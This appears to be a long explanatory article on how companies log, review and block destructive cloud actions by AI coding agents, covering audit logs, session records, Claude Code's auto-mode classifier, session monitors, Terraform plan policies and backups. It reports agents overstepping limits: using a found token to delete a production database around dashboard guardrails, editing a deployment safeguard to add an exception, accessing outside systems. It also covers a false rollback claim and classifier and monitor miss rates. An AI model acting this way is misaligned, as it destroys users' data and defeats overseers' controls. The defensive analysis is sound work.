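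Google marks agent requests in the service name. A request to its BigQuery database through MCP appears under `bigquery.googleapis.com/mcp`, so an auditor can find these requests by the `/mcp` suffix. The default settings leave a gap similar to the one on AWS, because a deletion that counts as writing data is not logged until somebody turns on the Data Access log.

Microsoft Azure makes a similar division. Its activity log records management operations automatically, but the customer has to set up resource logs to record operations on the data inside a resource. In 2025 Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID, which gives an agent its own identity in the customer's directory of users and programs. An agent that signs in with this identity should appear in the logs under its own name, but one that uses a developer's sign-in would still appear as the developer.

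Kubernetes runs programs across a group of machines and has its own API, so a deletion inside a cluster may never appear in the cloud provider's log. The cluster's operator chooses how much Kubernetes records about each kind of request. The level `None` records nothing; `Metadata` records who made the request, when, and on which object; `Request` adds the content of the request; and `RequestResponse` adds the reply as well. `Metadata` is usually enough to tell which account deleted which object, but this identifies the agent only if it has its own account.

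GitHub and GitLab host code and run many of the pipelines that deploy it, so their records mostly show who changed a pipeline, not what the pipeline later deleted. When GitHub launched its Copilot coding agent in 2025, it listed Copilot as the author of the agent's changes and the person who had assigned the task as co-author. GitLab uses a "composite identity" that combines its agent's service account with the identity of the person who made the request. Both approaches record the agent and the person together, much as an AWS log entry can list a developer's role next to the name of an MCP server. They work for each company's own agents, but if a different agent submits code from a laptop with the developer's credentials, the code host attributes the change to the developer.

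### An alert for deletions in production

On AWS, an alert for deletions by agents can use these fields:

| Field | Condition |
|---|---|
| `recipientAccountId` | The number of the production account |
| `eventName` | `DeleteDBInstance`, `DeleteDBCluster`, `DeleteDBSnapshot`, `DeleteTable`, `DeleteBucket`, `DeleteVolume`, `DeleteSnapshot`, `TerminateInstances`, `DeleteNodegroup` or `DeleteStack`, plus `DeleteObject`, `DeleteObjects` and `DeleteItem` if data events are on |
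| `userIdentity.invokedBy` | Ends in `-mcp.amazonaws.com` |
| `userIdentity.sessionContext.sessionIssuer.arn` | On the company's list of agent roles |
| `errorCode` | Absent |

The alert fires when a log entry records the deletion of a resource in the production account and contains the name of an AWS-managed MCP server or one of the company's agent roles. The message to the engineer should include the time, the caller's full identity, the request parameters and the event ID, so that she can see what was deleted and find the entry again.

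The account number identifies production only if production has its own account. A company that keeps test and production systems in one account would have to list the production resources individually and keep the list up to date. Alexey Grigorev, for example, had test and production systems in one Terraform project, so he would have needed such a list.

The condition on `errorCode` excludes deletions that AWS refused. Those are worth a separate, less urgent alert, because a refused deletion can reveal a misunderstanding before it does damage. Agents delete temporary files all the time, and engineers would soon ignore an alert on every `DeleteObject`, so it makes sense to limit file-deletion alerts to the buckets that matter.

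A company that hosts its agents on AgentCore may have to adapt the conditions on identity. Agents there can reach their tools through AgentCore Gateway. AWS logs calls to the gateway as `InvokeGateway` data events, which the customer has to switch on. These entries store the caller's identity differently because callers identify themselves with a web token instead of AWS's usual signature.

None of this prevents the deletion. The alert arrives afterwards, with some delay while AWS delivers the log, but it lets somebody start the recovery sooner.

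### What the platform log leaves out

The largest gap in AWS's marks, which AWS itself describes, is that Claude Code, Kiro and similar agents can run shell commands that send requests straight to AWS with the developer's credentials. These requests have no context key or session tag from an MCP server, so a policy that tests for either one doesn't apply. CloudTrail still logs them if they belong to a category that the trail covers. In AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*, the sample entry for a command-line request includes the name of the command, `cloudtrail.start-logging`, in the `userAgent` field. An auditor can tell from this that the request came from the command-line program, but not whether a person or a model wrote the command.

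Judging by the publicised cases, this gap matters a good deal in practice. AWS's marks wouldn't have identified the agent in any of the three. Grigorev's agent ran Terraform, so CloudTrail would have recorded an ordinary Terraform deletion under his credentials. The PocketOS agent sent its request to Railway, a different company. The Replit deletion happened months before AWS launched its managed servers. An audit log could still have shown which credential deleted what in each case. AWS recommends that agents use MCP servers where possible, and that companies consider removing the shell from agents that don't need it. Removing the shell is reasonable for a hosted agent with a narrow job, but a coding agent without one can't do much of what developers want it for.

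Some deletions never become cloud API requests. A program connected to a database can delete tables with a command in the database's own language. AWS can log requests that go through its RDS Data API, a web interface to some of its databases, but CloudTrail doesn't log the commands a program sends over an ordinary database connection. Replit's agent emptied a database without deleting the database itself. On AWS, a loss like that would probably appear only in the database's own log, if the company had turned that log on.

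Services also make further changes of their own after a request. If an agent asked EKS to delete a group of servers, EKS would then remove the individual parts. In a sample log entry from AWS, EKS deletes an instance profile, which gives a server its permissions, under the role `AWSServiceRoleForAmazonEKSNodegroup`. An auditor who starts from such an entry sees a deletion by EKS and has to find the agent's request in a different entry, perhaps several minutes older.

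It is less clear what happens when a service makes further calls with the developer's credentials, as CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure-as-code tool, can do. AWS defines the MCP context keys in terms of the request that the MCP server makes, and doesn't say whether they are passed on when the service that receives that request calls another. The alert above therefore includes `DeleteNodegroup` and `DeleteStack`, which set off the other deletions and so are the requests most likely to identify the agent.

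The log doesn't contain the instruction either, so even the `CallTool` entry, which records everything the agent sent to the tool, can't show whether the agent picked the database the developer meant.

### Separate roles for agents

Advocates of monitoring at the platform have a good answer to the shell problem, which is to give agents roles that people don't use. AWS recommends giving these roles narrower permissions than the equivalent roles for people and tagging them, for example with `Usage` set to `Agent`, so that a security team can list them across all its accounts. The developer selects the role in the agent's configuration. As long as the agent works under that role, the role's name appears in the log entry whether the request came from an MCP server, a shell or a script, and the alert above will match it.

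A separate role also makes it simpler to forbid deletions. If the role has no permission to delete databases, the agent can't use it to delete one by any route, and the company doesn't have to rely on a context key. A separate role can also make data events cheaper to log. CloudTrail can't filter these events by `invokedBy`, but it can filter them by the identity behind the request, so a company could log every file its agents delete without paying to log every file its other programs touch.

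How well this works depends on where the agent runs. A hosted agent already has its own role. In a pipeline, the company can give the agent's job a different role from the job that deploys the software. On a laptop, the developer usually chooses the role, and she may keep using her own because it already works. The security team can set a permission boundary, which is an upper limit on what a role can do, but a boundary on her ordinary role would restrict her work as well as the agent's. The context keys are still useful here because they limit what the agent does through a managed server without restricting her direct requests.

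The role also identifies an agent only while the agent uses it. The PocketOS agent instead used a token it found in an unrelated file, so a log would have attributed the deletion to that token. To rely on role names, companies therefore have to keep other credentials off the machines where agents work, which is difficult on a developer's laptop.

A role shared by all of a company's agents still doesn't identify the person behind each request. Putting the developer's name in the session name helps if the program requesting the credentials fills it in reliably. But no role adds the developer's instructions to the log, so an auditor who wants to see them still needs the agent's session record.

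## The case for watching the agent: session records and automated review

Advocates of session monitoring argue that the same API call can be right or wrong depending on the task. In the test database example, the request the developer wanted and a request to delete the other team's database would differ only in an identifier. To tell whether the agent picked the right one, an auditor needs a session record with her instruction, the list of databases the agent had just looked up, and preferably the text in which the model chose a name.

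An experiment in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* supports this argument. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, approves or blocks the agent's commands so that the user doesn't have to. When Anthropic gave the classifier only the commands, without the user's messages, it let the fewest dangerous commands through but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. An alert built on the audit log has the same limitation, because it can detect a drastic command but not whether anyone wanted it.

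A session record can also show trouble before any request reaches the cloud. It would have included the PocketOS agent's search for a token and Alexey Grigorev's agent unpacking the old state file, and someone reading along might have stopped either agent at that point.

### What a session record should contain

A good record lets someone unfamiliar with the run follow it from the instruction to the result without relying on the agent's summary. For the test database, it would contain roughly the following.

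| Part of the record | Contents in this example |
|---|---|
| Origin | The developer's name, her machine, the session identifier, and whether a person, a schedule or another agent started the run |
| Setup | The model, the harness version, the permission settings and the connected MCP servers |
| Instructions | Her request in full, plus any project rules that the harness gave the model |
| Model output | The text that came with the command, including any remark about which database she meant |
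| Commands | The exact command, the folder it ran in, and the cloud role it used |
| Results | The printed output, error messages, and the provider's request ID if the harness can get it |
| Approvals | Who or what allowed the command, and when |

The origin of an instruction matters most when one agent hands work to another. Anthropic points out that a subagent (an agent that another agent starts) receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so every task looks authorised. An auditor with only the subagent's record would be misled in the same way. The record therefore needs a link to the parent session, where the auditor can check whether a person asked for the work.

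The text of a command doesn't always show what it would do. Grigorev's `terraform destroy` would have read the same before and after the agent replaced the state file. For commands that depend on such a file, the harness should also save either a copy of the plan that Terraform printed or the file's fingerprint, a short code that changes when the contents change.

### Getting the record out of the harness

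Many harnesses save a transcript on the machine where the agent runs, which is little help to a security team if that machine is a developer's laptop or a temporary server that the pipeline soon deletes. A company can send the record to a central log with a hook, a program it supplies that the harness runs at a fixed point in its loop. Claude Code can run one hook before each tool call and another after the call succeeds. Both hooks receive the session identifier, the tool's name and its input, and the second also receives the output. A company should use both, because a log built only from the second would omit calls that failed or never finished.

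A hook fires once for each tool call, so a script that makes many requests to AWS produces a single log entry. A hook that runs before the call can also block it, so companies also use hooks to enforce rules.

Another way to record an agent's session is with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting records of what software does. Its conventions for generative AI give the parts of an agent's run common names, so a company can search the records of several vendors' agents together. Each run is recorded as a trace, a set of nested, timed entries called spans. The outer span, `invoke_agent`, covers the whole run and contains spans for the requests to the model and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. The field `gen_ai.conversation.id` links the spans of one conversation, and `gen_ai.tool.call.id` identifies a single tool call.

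The default settings can leave important content out of the session record. OpenTelemetry's conventions make messages, tool arguments and results optional because they can be large and sensitive. Claude Code's export likewise includes the length of a user's prompt but omits the text unless somebody turns it on. A company that enables the export and changes nothing else gets a timeline of tool calls without the user's instruction, which is the main reason to keep a session record.

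### Masking secrets and personal data

Keeping the full text also creates a risk, because session records easily pick up secrets. A command may include a password. An agent investigating a failed login may print a configuration file, which puts every key in that file into the record. Personal data gets in when an agent queries a customer table or looks at a few rows of training data.

The best place to remove secrets and personal data from a session record is the machine where the agent runs, before the record goes to a central log or a reviewing model. Programs can find many secrets by their format. AWS access keys, for example, begin with fixed letters. Names and addresses are harder to find. When an agent queries customer data, a company might store the query and the number of rows it returned, but not the rows themselves.

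Masking can also remove too much. A session record without database names would have the same defect as the SageMaker log entry with its asterisks. It is usually better to leave resource identifiers readable and replace each secret with a label that stays the same wherever the secret appears. At PocketOS, such a label would have let an auditor match the token in the deletion request to the unrelated file without seeing the token's value.

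### Classifiers that check each command

Nobody can read every agent session a busy engineering team runs, so companies increasingly have models do it. A model can check each command before it runs, or it can read whole sessions. Claude Code's auto mode is the best documented example of the first approach, and Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026.

In auto mode, the harness allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and commands that the user's own narrow rules permit. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, because version control makes those edits easy to review. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and calls to outside tools. In Anthropic's published evaluation, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's text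 or the results of the calls.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags the command, the second stage reasons through the same material and can overturn the block. If the command stays blocked, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness prompts the user. If a pipeline job has no user to prompt, the harness ends the process.

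More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or turning off logs. The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorised the exact action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job whose name looks like the closest match. The classifier should block this because the user never identified that job, which might belong to a colleague. The test database that closely resembles another database presents almost the same problem.

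Anthropic measured two kinds of error: false alarms, where the classifier blocks a harmless action, and misses, where it allows a dangerous one.

| Test set | Sample | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user authorised | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
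| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The middle row is the most relevant to cloud deletions, but its 17 percent represents about nine of only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The false-alarm rate is more certain, although even 0.4 percent adds up over thousands of commands.

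In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The session may well be the right place to look for consent, but a model can misread an instruction even when it has the full text.

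Auto mode does much worse when instructions are ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 prompts about deploying and running software. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open which objects it covered, how many systems the action might affect, or how risky the action was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81 percent of the dangerous ones, partly because 93 of the actions were edits to project files, which never go to the classifier. Among the 160 that did, the classifier still missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous actions and blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones.

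Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so they don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's. That seems right, but vague requests to tidy something up are common in operations work, and the higher miss rate is probably the better guide for those. The file edits matter too, because Grigorev's loss also began with a changed file.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports more favourable figures. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, and auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. This is better evidence of approval fatigue, the habit of clicking through prompts, than of how auto mode compares with a careful engineer, because the commands were obviously dangerous, unlike those of Ji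 and colleagues, and the testers weren't working on their own systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

According to the same post, the figures of 6.3 and 2.4 percent for serious harm that users hadn't requested are shares of sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, which @IT's report didn't make clear. They don't mean that such harm is routine in ordinary use. It is also hard to know how much of the difference between the two figures is due to the classifier, because users who choose auto mode may do different work from those who approve commands by hand, and because a model did the grading.

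Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted artificial attacks in coding sessions, and Anthropic later strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work. The miss rate on the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. The classifier evidently needed information that the user's messages and the commands didn't contain. For a cloud deletion, the equivalent might be whether a database has a recent backup or any active connections, and the cloud provider has that information.

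The classifier can be very useful, though, when a command clearly doesn't match the task. An Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked the command. CloudTrail would have recorded this as an administrator granting a role, which is routine.

### Models that read whole sessions

Some problems are easier to recognise over a whole run than in any one command. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews full sessions, including the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. After its agents broke into the machine-learning site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI extended monitoring to all internal work in which Astra uses tools,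 including tests and training. The system pages people who can stop the work. OpenAI now runs a similar monitor on customers' sessions when Astra uses tools.

Anthropic removes the agent's own words from its classifier's input so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, while OpenAI's monitor checks them for signs of the agent's intent. Anthropic regards the methods as complementary, since its own can catch a harmful action with innocent-looking reasoning and OpenAI's can catch an innocent-looking action whose reasoning suggests harmful intent.

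OpenAI's monitor grades behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 means the action seems to be part of a broader plan against the user's wishes. According to OpenAI, only false alarms and artificial tests have triggered level 4.

The published counts come from a simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 past internal Codex tasks, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redo it. Another model imitated the tools' replies. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063 percent) and 73 of Sol's (0.135 percent) at level 3 or above. Neither model received a level 4 flag. Flags at levels 1 and 2 were far more common, at 13.62 percent of tasks for Astra and 19.46 percent for Sol.

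For Astra, that is about 7,400 tasks with minor flags and 34 with serious ones. A small team can read 34 sessions in a day or two but won't read 7,400, so the review depends heavily on whether the monitor grades severity correctly. The counts don't show whether it does, because they include unconfirmed flags and omit sessions the monitor wrongly passed. Astra may also behave differently in live work, since its reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6 percent of the simulated runs.

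One of the level 3 examples took place in a deployment pipeline. The user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed production deployments only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to add an exception and then tried to deploy. An audit log might show little more than a deployment attempt by a role that was allowed to deploy. The session shows the change to the safeguard, but it also shows that the user had asked for the deployment. A reviewer would have to judge whether that request covered adding the exception, and Anthropic's classifier often gets this sort of question wrong.

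Whole-session review also tends to come late. Paging someone helps when a harmful run lasts for hours, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. If the monitor doesn't flag a session, the company may take months to find out. An OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI didn't learn of this until August, at least six weeks later. The access happened before OpenAI extended its monitoring, so it might find out sooner today. But OpenAI then took at least ten more days to tell the Australian government, on 10 September, and a better monitor wouldn't have shortened that delay.

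### Errors that the agent and the reviewer share

Anthropic's classifier is a Claude model that checks Claude, and critics of automated review worry that both will make the same mistakes. The companies' own accounts offer some support for this. OpenAI attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to eagerness to finish the task and to reading the user's instructions too permissively. Most of the Anthropic classifier's errors were also permissive readings, in which it accepted consent that didn't cover the action. If an agent takes "clean up" as permission to delete, a reviewer with similar training may well do the same.

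Vague instructions could also explain this, since they are hard for anyone to interpret, including an engineer from another team. A company could test this by having a model from a different developer review the same commands and checking whether both models miss the same ones. If they do, the instructions are probably the cause, and a different reviewer won't help much.

Giving the reviewer different information is another way to keep it independent. When Anthropic added the agent's text and the tool results to its classifier's input, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond the user's authorisation. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and exposes the classifier less to the agent's framing. But a classifier that sees only the shorter transcript can't tell where an identifier came from. In the test-database example, it could tell that the developer hadn't given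 an exact name. It would need the whole session to check whether the agent had found the name in a list or made it up.

### Effects missing from the record

Even a complete session record may not show what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of how to approve coding agents' commands, describes a case in which a user asked for a database migration, a change to the database's structure. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested, but the command also dropped three tables. The researchers' system caught this by first running the command in an isolated environment and reporting that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

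This weakens the claim that only the session can separate a right call from a wrong one. The session contained the task and the command, and both looked fine. The effect on the database revealed the problem. After a real deletion, that evidence would be in the provider's log or the database's own log, so an auditor needs a way to trace the session record to those logs. The provider's request ID can link them because CloudTrail also stores it, but a command-line program may not print it.

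### How far to trust stated reasoning

The weakest evidence in a session record is the agent's explanation after the event, such as the Replit agent's false claim about the rollback. Reasoning that the model wrote before acting is better evidence, but it may not include everything that affected the model's choice. Outsiders can't always see that reasoning, either. OpenAI notes that Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, compared it with an older model because Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought.

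OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) acknowledged that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. It described monitoring that reasoning as an additional layer of protection and the model's alignment as the main one.

Losing the chain of thought may matter less for catching database deletions. OpenAI's evaluations indicate that a monitor could flag highly destructive actions from the actions alone. The reasoning matters more afterwards, when somebody has to work out whether the agent made an honest mistake, because the actions can look the same either way. A company that mainly wants to catch deletions can therefore base its alerts on the instruction and the command, and keep the reasoning for the investigation.

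## The case for checking commands before they run

An alert about a deletion arrives after the cloud provider has accepted the request. Supporters of checking commands first argue that this is too late for a production database, however good the log or session record is, and a rough calculation supports their argument.

### How late an alert arrives

In a post quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Jer Crane describes a deletion at PocketOS that took nine seconds and a single API call. To illustrate the scale, suppose an agent deleted a database that quickly on AWS, in an account with an alert on the audit log. This example is hypothetical, since PocketOS used Railway.

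The log entry first has to reach the monitoring system. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average of about five minutes, without a guarantee. In *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, Cox (2023) measured an average of about two and a half minutes in his company's accounts, with a 99th percentile of just over five. The monitoring system then has to run its rule. The fastest rules in Microsoft Sentinel, a security monitoring service, run once a minute on a two-minute delay. Finally, an engineer has to respond. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for the most urgent systems and 30 minutes for others.

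| Delay | AWS's stated average | Cox's measured average | Less urgent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log delivery | 5 min | 2.5 min | 5 min |
| Rule evaluation | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min |
| Engineer's response | 5 min | 5 min | 30 min |
| Total | 12 min | 9.5 min | 37 min |
| Multiple of nine seconds | 80 | 63 | 247 |

Sentinel's ordinary scheduled rules have a five-minute delay instead of two. The delay allows for late log entries, so it partly overlaps with the delivery time, and adding all of it would overstate the total.

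Faster logging wouldn't save the database. AWS says EventBridge passes on CloudTrail events in near real time, although database events reach CloudTrail only on a best-effort basis. Even if events were delivered and evaluated instantly, the engineer's five minutes would be 33 times as long as the deletion. A program could disable the agent's credential within seconds, which might save the next database if the agent was working through a list, but it couldn't stop the request that set off the alert. Elastic's *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deleted* (2020), a ready-made alert for AWS's managed databases, matches only deletions that have succeeded.

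The calculation starts at the deletion request, but an agent may do something odd well before that, as Alexey Grigorev's agent did. An alert on the earlier step could arrive in time. But it's much harder to write a rule for an unpacked archive or an unusually long plan than for a deleted database.

### Inspecting a Terraform plan

Terraform offers the clearest checkpoint because it produces a plan of its changes before making them. Suppose an agent edits an online shop's Terraform files to add a reporting service and also turns on encryption for the production database. Terraform can't encrypt an existing AWS database in place, so it plans to delete the database and create an empty one. The plan contains 12 additions, 3 changes and this one replacement.

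The summary line would read "Plan: 13 to add, 3 to change, 1 to destroy." Terraform counts the replacement as both an addition and a deletion rather than separately, as the sample output in the forum thread *Terraform plan* shows. A reviewer who reads only that line might assume the one resource being deleted is an old test server.

A program can read the plan in more detail. The pipeline saves it to a file with `terraform plan -out=release.tfplan` and converts it with `terraform show -json release.tfplan`. According to HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*, the result includes a list called `resource_changes`, with the planned action for each resource and its full address. The database's entry would contain these fields, among others:

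```
{
  "address": "module.shop.aws_db_instance.orders",
  "type": "aws_db_instance",
  "change": {"actions": ["delete", "create"]},
  "action_reason": "replace_because_cannot_update"
}
```

The last field explains the replacement, but HashiCorp describes these codes as display hints that may change, so a rule should test the actions instead. The following rule is for Open Policy Agent (OPA), a free program that checks data against rules in a language called Rego:

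```
package terraform

holds_data := {"aws_db_instance", "aws_rds_cluster",
               "aws_dynamodb_table", "aws_s3_bucket"}

deny contains msg if {
    some item in input.resource_changes
    item.type in holds_data
    "delete" in item.change.actions
    msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted or replaced", [item.address])
}
```

The rule flags any resource of a listed type whose planned actions include a deletion. For the shop's plan, it returns one message with the address of the orders database, and the pipeline stops before `terraform apply`. The 12 additions and 3 changes produce no messages. If the agent removes the encryption change, the rest of the plan can go ahead.

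Small mistakes can make such a rule useless without any visible error. HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform* explains that HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service, passes a plan if the rule returns an empty list. The service also combines the plan with information about the run, so the rule has to read `input.plan.resource_changes` there. A rule with the wrong path would find no changes and pass every plan. A sample HashiCorp rule for checking tags reads only the last action in each list. Anyone who adapted it to catch deletions would miss the deletion of the orders database, because the last action there is "create". OPA 1.0 also changed the syntax in December 2024, as env0 notes, and many published samples use the old form. The safest course is to test the rule on a plan it should reject.

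Some companies score the whole plan instead. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform Testing* gives each deletion, creation and modification a weight, and a plan passes automatically only if it scores below 30 and changes no permissions. For a group of servers that AWS scales up and down, a deletion counts for 100, a creation for 10 and a modification for 1. One deletion stops the plan from passing, but so do three creations, so the score is a poor guide to whether anything would be lost. It may still help catch a plan far larger than the task, such as Grigorev's plan for about a hundred resources.

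Plan inspection has its own gaps. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* warns that a plan doesn't contain every value, because some are unknown until Terraform applies it. This matters little for deletions, since the address and type of an existing database are known. A larger problem is that someone can inspect one plan and apply another. The pipeline should apply the exact file that it inspected. Terraform rejects that file if the state has changed in the meantime, which would have helped Grigorev, whose state file changed between his instruction and the deletion. The company should also keep the rule where the agent can't edit it.

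### Kubernetes and pipeline approvals

Plan inspection covers only Terraform, but Kubernetes can check requests in its own API. After the API server confirms a caller's identity and permissions, it runs admission checks on requests to create, change or delete objects, and any check can reject the request. For a deletion, the check receives the caller's account and the object's name and current contents, including its labels. A company can therefore block the deletion of any object labelled as production, whether the request came from an agent, a script or an engineer.

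A request may not show all its effects. Deleting a namespace, which is a named section of a cluster, deletes everything inside it. Deleting a program's claim on storage can also delete the underlying disk, depending on a setting stored in a different object. A good rule has to cover these cases explicitly. The company also has to decide whether the cluster should reject all changes that need checking or let them through unchecked if the checking program is down.

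An approval gate in a pipeline holds a job until a particular person approves it. On GitHub, a gate can also withhold the production credentials until then, which makes it stronger than an approval prompt in the harness because an agent in an earlier job doesn't have them. But the approver sees only what the pipeline shows, usually the code and its test results. If the job runs a long deployment script, the approver may have to read all of it to find a deletion, unless an earlier job has published a Terraform plan.

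Teams can also turn off such a gate for convenience. HCP Terraform can apply a successful plan automatically, and HashiCorp publishes a sample policy, `block_auto_apply_runs`, that checks for this setting. An organisation that relies on human approval would want such a check on every production workspace.

### Gateways and system-call sensors

A gateway is a program that relays an agent's traffic to a database or an API and can block some of it. A database gateway usually holds the database password, so the agent can connect only through the gateway. It receives each statement before the database does and could block one that drops a table or deletes rows without a condition limiting which ones. This covers losses like the one at Replit, which a cloud audit log would probably have missed. However, the text of a statement doesn't show how many rows it would delete, and a call to a stored function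 may delete data without mentioning deletion.

For an API gateway, the equivalent information is the tool's name and arguments. A request to delete a particular database is easy to recognise, but the effect of a request to run a script is harder to recognise because the gateway would have to determine what the script does.

Checking commands before they run works only if the agent has no other way to reach the resource, a limit that AWS concedes for its own MCP servers. Railway's dashboard had guardrails, including staged changes, which hold edits for review until somebody deploys them. The PocketOS agent bypassed these by calling an older API operation, as Abdelwahab acknowledges. He also claims that the fixed set of tools on Railway's own MCP server makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue", but this only limits what an agent can do through that server. It doesn't stop an agent that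 finds a token and calls the API itself, as the PocketOS agent did. AWS's concession is more credible than Railway's assurance because AWS is describing a limit of something it sells. Vendors' figures for how many harmful commands their gateways stop also deserve caution until somebody independent has tested them.

Sensors in the operating system work one level lower. A program makes a system call whenever it needs the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A sensor can record these calls for every process that the agent starts, including those launched by a script that the harness logs as one command. Some sensors can also block a call.

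When an agent deletes cloud resources through the provider's command-line program, a sensor can read the full command as the program starts, but if the agent uses its own Python script, the sensor may detect little more than an encrypted connection to the provider. Sensors are more useful for detecting local steps before a deletion, such as replacing Grigorev's state file or opening the file that held the PocketOS token. But agents open and replace files constantly, so the company would have to list the sensitive files in advance.

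### Approval fatigue

Checkpoints often ask a person to approve a command, and the main objection is that people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic reported in its original post on auto mode that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission prompts, and its August 2026 figure is 97 percent.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If 3 percent of prompts were for actions the user didn't want, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 percent. The trend within a session is better evidence. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, the testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, which would normally make people more careful.

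People also turn the prompts off, so a check that interrupts them too often may soon protect nothing. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62 percent of users have either worked that way or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to emphasise them. Still, they describe what users did with their settings, so they don't depend on guesses about how closely anyone was reading.

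### Asking only about what matters

Defenders of human approval reply that a company should require approval only for actions that are irreversible or affect shared resources. Requiring it for every action in the shop's plan would mean 16 requests. Spacelift's *Plan policy* describes rules that can reject a plan or attach a warning, and one sample from Spacelift sends every update and deletion to a person, which would mean four requests. Under the defenders' rule, only the orders database would require approval.

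Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to larger, less frequent questions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, against 3 percent of single permission requests. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans. It doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous deletion, because they may reject many plans over matters of taste, such as how to design the program.

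Commands that affect shared resources should be checked before they run, even when the company can easily replace those resources. In a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs programs) and to delete jobs that were training models on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode's classifier blocked these actions, which would have left the machines intact but destroyed colleagues' work in progress.

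A company can't rely on the agent to decide when to ask for confirmation. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* that cues about wide or irreversible consequences barely reduced agents' readiness to act when confirmations were off. The checkpoint therefore needs its own list of protected resources, and somebody has to maintain that list. The checkpoint won't protect a database that nobody added, or one left off as a "test" database that has gradually filled with real customer data.

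The content of an approval prompt matters as much as how often it appears. Grigorev would have given the same answer to a prompt that only repeated `terraform destroy`, but he might have answered differently if it had listed the production database and the date of its last backup. Sending the prompt to someone who knows the resource also helps, and that may not be the person who started the agent.

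Approval is harder to get for overnight pipelines, since nobody may be available to answer. If a repair needs a deletion, waiting until morning prolongs the outage. The company can page an engineer, or let the agent do everything except the deletion and leave that step pending. Both options are slower than letting the agent finish, and the company has to accept that delay in advance for resources it can't risk losing.

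### Making deletion reversible

Any checkpoint will eventually let a bad command through, so its advocates also want to make deletions reversible. The simplest measure on AWS is deletion protection, a setting that must be turned off before anyone can delete the database. Elastic's *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled* alerts when someone turns it off. For the reasons in the calculation above, the alert isn't much help if the same agent can turn off the setting and delete the database seconds later, so the agent's role should not have permission to change the setting. That permission also covers routine work such as resizing a database, which the agent would no longer be able to do. The setting protects only the database as a whole, so a program connected to it can still delete the tables inside.

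Backups help only if they survive the deletion. In the notes on its deletion alert, Elastic explains that deleting an AWS database also deletes its backups unless someone keeps a final snapshot, and it recommends requiring one for every deletion. It is safer to keep copies in a separate account under a separate identity, so that no credential the agent can reach can delete them. The production system needs permission to add copies but not to remove them. A company that makes copies nightly can still lose up to a day of data. It should also practise restoring a copy.

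The third measure is to delay the deletion itself, as Railway now does for deletions through its API. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion only if someone made it in the dashboard, even though programs work faster and with less supervision than people. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the change a week after the incident, and Railway now also delays deleting the backups.

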